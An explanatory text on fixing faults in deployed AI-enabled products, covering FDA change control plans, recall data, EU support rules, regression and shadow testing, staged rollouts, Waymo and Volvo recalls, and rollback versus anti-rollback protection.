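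Medical devices face stricter control. A maker that significantly changes a device on the US market usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. In the most common procedure, known as 510(k), the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. A software change that only restores the performance the FDA originally cleared generally needs no new application, but a retrained model that behaves differently may need one.

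Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes before the maker has made them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan together with the application for the device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
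- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks

Suppose a device looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain the model on images from new scanners, as long as each new version finds at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a fixed set of 400 scans. If a version passes this test and the others in the plan, the maker can release it without a new application. If it fails, the old version stays in use. The maker can't use the plan to make the device detect tumours instead, because changes must stay within its intended use.

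A version that really finds only 93 percent of bleeds has about a 7 percent chance of passing this test by luck. If the maker tries ten such versions and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 50 percent. A good plan therefore limits how often the maker can reuse the same test scans.

These plans suit faults that the maker can foresee, such as poorer results on a new scanner. They help less with unexpected faults, because a change that the plan doesn't describe has to go through the normal procedure. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original one.

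Recalls suggest that many corrections to AI medical devices are needed soon after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors.

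A medical recall can be a software update on site, so hospitals don't always send the device back. The fault may also lie outside the model, because a scanner with an AI function has many other parts that can fail. The 43 percent is partly a result of timing. A device that the FDA authorised in early 2024 had less than a year in which to be recalled, so it could add only early recalls to the count. Still, three recalls per affected device suggests that makers should plan for repeated corrections from the start.

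### After support ends

A correction requires somebody who still has the training data, the software tools and a reason to do the work. Many devices stay in use after that support ends. A factory may run a machine for 20 years, while the manufacturer of its camera stops updating the camera's model after five. Any fault that appears after that will remain until the machine is retired.

US recalls do not expire, but manufacturers generally must repair a car for free only if it was first sold within the 15 years before the recall notice. A car can lose its connection long before that. When AT&T shut down its 3G network in February 2022, many older American cars lost their wireless services because their modems couldn't use a newer network. A manufacturer that relied on over-the-air updates would have had to bring these cars into a workshop to update them.

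The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets minimum support for many products that contain software. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The maker must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The period must reflect how long users can reasonably expect the product to last, so a maker of long-lived industrial equipment should offer more than five years. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after release or until the support period ends, whichever is later, which helps people who buy devices second-hand.

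The act is about security, however, and defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit. If somebody can make a factory camera overlook a person by putting a printed sticker on a jacket, the maker may have to fix it. But the act probably doesn't require a correction when the camera overlooks people in an ordinary new jacket, because nobody is attacking it, even though a worker could be hurt just as badly.

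The act also excludes cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law and medical devices covered by EU medical device rules. Those laws have their own safety requirements, but UN Regulation No. 156 doesn't specify how long a carmaker has to keep producing updates. The new Product Liability Directive at least gives makers a reason to keep supplying safety updates while they can still be held liable.

Industrial buyers can negotiate better protection than the law gives them before they sign a contract. They can ask for a support period as long as the machine's expected life, or have a third party hold the software and release it to them if the maker stops supporting the product. For a trained model, the third party must also hold the training data and the code used to build the model. With only the finished model, an engineer could keep the camera running but would find it very hard to retrain it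 to recognize the new jacket.

An owner without such an agreement can still restrict the component to conditions in which it works, or switch to the fallback permanently. For example, a plant could keep using the camera to count parts but protect people with a light curtain, which stops the machine when something breaks its beams.

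## Checking a correction and reversing a bad one

A correction can reach every device and still leave the fault in place or cause a new one. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's driverless taxis predict the behaviour of other road users. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September, and some cars then began driving past stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to the new predictions' effect on an existing function, which makes a car move when it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The function had not caused this problem before, but with the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

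### Why a better model can still be worse

Retraining has similar side effects, because a neural network uses the same stored numbers for everything it recognises. Training it on more bridge shadows changes numbers that it also uses to recognise cyclists and lorries.

A correction can introduce new errors even when it lowers the overall error rate. Suppose the old model gets 1,000 of 100,000 recorded scenes wrong and the new one gets 800 wrong. The new model may have fixed 500 errors and made 300 new ones. If most of those 300 involve cyclists, the new model is probably more dangerous, even though its error rate is a fifth lower.

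Retraining can also make the old threshold unsuitable. If the retrained model gives slightly higher obstacle probabilities to everything, a car set to brake at 50 percent will brake more often, even if the model is no worse at telling a shadow from an obstacle.

### Tests before release

Engineers start by replaying the original failure through the new version, on the same kind of chip the device uses. If the model trained on that recording, passing this test means little, because the model may have learned only that scene and nothing about shadows in general. Engineers should keep some recordings of the fault out of the training data so they can test on those too. They can also vary the scene, such as by darkening the shadow or turning the camera by a degree.

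Engineers next run both versions on the regression set, a fixed collection of recordings with known correct answers. It should contain ordinary driving, real emergencies and every fault engineers have fixed before. They compare the results scene by scene and look separately at groups such as cyclists or night driving, because the overall average would not show the 300 new errors in the example above.

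The new model can then run in real cars beside the old one. Both receive the same camera images, but only the old model's output reaches the brakes. The car saves a recording when the two disagree. If 1,000 cars each drive an hour a day and make ten decisions a second, they make 36 million decisions daily. Disagreement on one decision in 100,000 would give engineers 360 recordings a day to examine, from roads that are not in the regression set.

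Silent running needs a chip fast enough to run two models, which many devices lack. It also can't reveal errors that both models make. Because the new model never controls the car, engineers don't see what would have happened after its first different decision. Silent running would still have shown a disagreement if Waymo's new software had chosen to drive on past a school bus while the old software stayed stopped.

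### How many kilometres without an error are enough

Error-free trials limit the likely error rate in the same way as fault-free hours of testing. After *n* independent trials without an error, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below

**1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n***

To show that a car makes fewer than one false activation per 100,000 km, engineers need about 300,000 km of driving without one. Five test cars that each cover 500 km a day would take 120 days. A thousand customers' cars that each cover 40 km a day would take about eight days, but those customers and the drivers behind them would bear the risk of the test.

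A single false activation doesn't have to end the test, but it raises the distance.

| False activations during the test | Distance needed to show fewer than one per 100,000 km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 km |
| 1 | 474,000 km |
| 2 | 630,000 km |
| 3 | 775,000 km |

Engineers should set the distance and decide how many errors to allow before they start driving. If they keep driving until the figures look good, the confidence is lower than 95 percent.

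The test can also fail good corrections. A version that brakes wrongly once per 300,000 km on average is three times better than required, yet it has only a 37 percent chance of driving that far without a false activation. To pass reliably, makers have to exceed the requirement by a much larger margin or drive much further.

Distance driven also means little unless it includes the conditions that caused the fault. The 2021 Accord braked at two bridges, so 300,000 km on open motorway would not test a fix. The relevant trial is one pass under a bridge with a dark shadow. If the old software braked on one pass in ten, engineers need about 30 passes without braking to show any improvement, and about 300 to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

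### Release to a few devices first

A maker can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to 1 percent of the devices, then perhaps 10 percent, and then the rest. Suppose 100,000 cars each brake wrongly an average of 0.01 times a month, and an update makes this ten times worse. In a week, 1,000 updated cars would brake wrongly about 23 times instead of about two. The maker would notice and stop the rollout. If every car had received the update, there would have been about 2,300 wrong activations in the same week.

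Smaller changes are hard to detect in a small release. If the update made the braking 20 percent worse, the 1,000 cars would produce about three false activations instead of two, which could easily be chance. For two groups of cars that drive the same distance, a rough test is to divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. With 20 false activations under the old version and 10 under the new, the result is 1.8, so even an apparent halving isn't conclusive. With 40 and 20, the result is 2.6, so the halving is unlikely to be chance.

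The groups have to be comparable. Owners who volunteer for early updates may drive differently from others, so the maker should choose cars at random. Both versions should also run during the same weeks, because low winter sun can change the error rate without any change to the software. The counts should come from the cars' own records rather than from complaints.

A staged release takes time, though, and cars still waiting for the correction keep the old fault. A maker may reasonably shorten the stages when the fault is dangerous and the correction is simple.

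### Did Waymo's school-bus correction work?

Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, by which time all of them had the new software. The recall covers releases of its fifth-generation driving system from 20 August up to, but not including, the 5 November release. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

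The fleet drove enough miles to show quickly whether the correction had worked. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, so 12 citations in seven weeks is about one per 1.2 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, 3.6 million miles without a citation would have been good evidence of an improvement, and the fleet covers that in less than two weeks. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation, and most of those miles were probably nowhere near a school bus.

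Austin, Texas, provides a better count because the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day.

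Those five violations are weak evidence that the correction failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the 19 violations ran from 19 August to 14 November, and the rollout finished on 17 November. The district was still right to object to the assurance, since Waymo gave it on the day the rollout started.

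Later violations are harder to dismiss. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 violations by mid-January 2026, up from 19 in November, though Education Week (2026) gives 23. In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars, and two or three more violations followed. The test was too small to show whether the problem was fixed, since even 100 approaches to a bus without a violation would only have shown that the error rate was below about 3 percent.

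Austin had five violations in the eight weeks after the rollout, or about 0.6 a week, down from 1.5. But if schools were closed for three of those weeks, we would expect about eight violations in the other five weeks at the old rate, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 19 percent of the time. The Austin figures therefore show that violations continued, but not whether the correction made them less frequent.

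At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Replaying the car's software alone would not have revealed this error, so a regression test for such a car should include wrong answers from the people who assist it.

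Waymo believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true, since five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, and the district still records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. To show this, Waymo would have to publish the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for its cars and for human drivers on the same streets. Even if its cars had a lower rate than human drivers, they could still have a defect that Waymo could fix.

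In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The rate didn't necessarily rise, because the faulty release was widespread for only about two months before the update was complete, while the regulator went on collecting reports for longer. The total number of incidents is confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to a blog post about the filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, later changes may have fixed problems that the first correction left.

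### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has also corrected the same kind of freeway mistake more than once. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars drove past closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

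It began installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave the zones more weight relative to other hazards and slowed a car that might be in one.

The mistakes returned in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo described the circumstances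 as unusual and knew of no collisions or injuries.

For the second recall that day, Waymo had instead completed the update before filing, on 6 November. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly hid the officer from view.

The spring events also show why errors on the road often aren't independent. All 13 happened on three days, because one misread closure can trap every car that reaches it. Statistically, they are closer to three events than to 13. If such a closure occurs about once a month, engineers need three months without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the rate has fallen at all. The first incidents in the November recall came just over three months after Waymo resumed freeway driving.

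In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Phil Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, criticised the company's speed of response before the autumn incidents. He argues that a company that put safety first would have started investigating after the single event of 11 April, without waiting for five more. This is a fair demand for a fleet with identical software, because any car could repeat another's mistake. Waymo reacted faster when an empty car drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it restricted driving that same day at times and places with a risk of floods, and developed the final remedy afterwards.

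Such a restriction protects people immediately but makes the eventual correction harder to check. While no Waymo drives on a freeway without a person on board, the fleet collects no evidence of how the new software handles closed lanes in normal service. Waymo will need to test the software in simulation, on closed tracks and in cars with safety drivers, then return to freeways in small stages.

### A camera update that disabled Volvo's brakes

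A correction can also introduce a far more dangerous fault than the one it was meant to fix, as Volvo's did in 2025. The company recalled cars whose rear-view cameras could fail in reverse (recall 25V-282) and sent out new software wirelessly. NHTSA confirms that this update caused the brake defect behind a second recall, 25V-392, which Volvo issued on 12 June for 11,469 plug-in hybrid and electric vehicles from model years 2020 to 2026.

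A car with the faulty update could lose its brakes completely if it coasted downhill for at least 100 seconds without the driver touching a pedal. The fault occurred only in settings that use the electric motor to slow the car strongly, called "B" mode in the hybrids and one-pedal driving in the electric cars. There had been one serious incident, captured on camera.

Volvo advised owners not to drive the car, and to keep this motor braking turned off, until they had installed another update. NHTSA advised them to stop using the two modes and download the new software as soon as the car offered it. By 15 July, about 1,000 cars, or 9 percent, still didn't have the update. That is a high completion rate after a month, but the remaining owners' safety depended on having read the warning.

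Nothing in NHTSA's description suggests that a trained model was at fault, but the lesson for regression tests applies to trained models too. A test of the rear-view camera and a one-minute test of the brakes on a hill would both have passed. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 km in 100 seconds, so engineers would have needed a long descent, or a simulated one, to find the fault. When an update replaces shared software, the regression tests have to cover functions that nobody meant to change, and some have to run for a long time.

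### Going back to the old version

Rollback is often the quickest remedy for a bad update because the old version already exists and its faults are known. Returning Volvo's cars to the earlier software would have brought back the camera fault but kept the brakes working, which is clearly better. Waymo's school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, so returning to the previous release would probably have stopped it too, but would also have undone every other improvement made since.

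Many devices prepare for this by storing two copies of their software:

1. The device runs copy A and writes the new version over copy B.
2. It restarts from copy B on trial.
3. If the new software confirms within, say, a minute that it is working, copy B becomes the normal version.
4. If it crashes or never confirms, the bootloader (the small program that starts the device) goes back to copy A by itself.

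This automatic return protects only against software that doesn't start. A model that starts normally but brakes at every bridge passes the check. Designers can improve the check slightly by having the device run the model on a few stored images and compare the results with the expected ones, which would catch a damaged file. Only field rates can reveal poor decisions on the road, and the maker then has to order the rollback.

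Keeping two copies also takes twice the storage. A microcontroller with one megabyte can't hold two 700-kilobyte versions, so a small sensor may have to download its old version again and do nothing in the meantime. If the new version converts saved settings, such as the camera's calibration values, to a new format, the old version may not be able to read them unless the device has kept the originals.

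In October 2021, Tesla reversed an update within two days. It released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to a limited group of owners on 23 October, and by the next day drivers were reporting false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. Tesla disabled automatic emergency braking and temporarily went back to version 10.2. It released a corrected version on 25 October and then recalled 11,704 cars. According to its recall report, two chips in the driving computer lost communication after the car woke from a standby mode, which made the vision networks run unevenly. Tests that always began with a freshly started car could have missed the fault. The limited release kept the number of affected cars small because the fault was frequent enough for drivers to notice within hours, whereas one that occurred once a year per car would have gone unnoticed and reached every owner.

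### When security rules block a return

Attackers can misuse rollback by installing an old version that has a security hole they know about but still carries the maker's genuine digital signature, then using the hole to break in. Anti-rollback protection prevents this by giving each release a security version number. The chip records the lowest number it will accept, using memory whose value can only increase, such as fuses that can each be burned only once. The bootloader refuses any release with a lower number, even if the maker sends it.

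Suppose release 7 has security version 3 and a good braking model. Release 8 has security version 4, closes a security hole and contains a retrained model. Once the device has accepted release 8, it raises its minimum security version to 4. If the new model then turns out to brake at shadows, the device will reject release 7, even from the second stored copy, although the old model had nothing to do with the security hole.

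The maker can keep ordinary model updates reversible by raising the security version only when a release closes a security hole. It can also store the model as a separate file with its own signature and version number, so that the device can combine the secure firmware of release 8 with the model from release 7. The maker then has to test each permitted combination. If release 8 scales the camera images differently, for example, the old model will receive pictures unlike any in its training data.

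If the device has only one package, the maker can still put the old model into a new release 9 with security version 4. This requires a new build, new tests and, in Europe, possibly a new approval, so it is wise to prepare the package before release 8 goes out. The maker can also delay raising the minimum until field rates confirm the new model, but this lets attackers reinstall release 7 in the meantime.

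A separate model file needs its own anti-rollback protection. An old model may have a weakness, such as overlooking a person because of a printed sticker, that an attacker would want to restore. The maker should therefore be able to block individual model versions without blocking all earlier ones.
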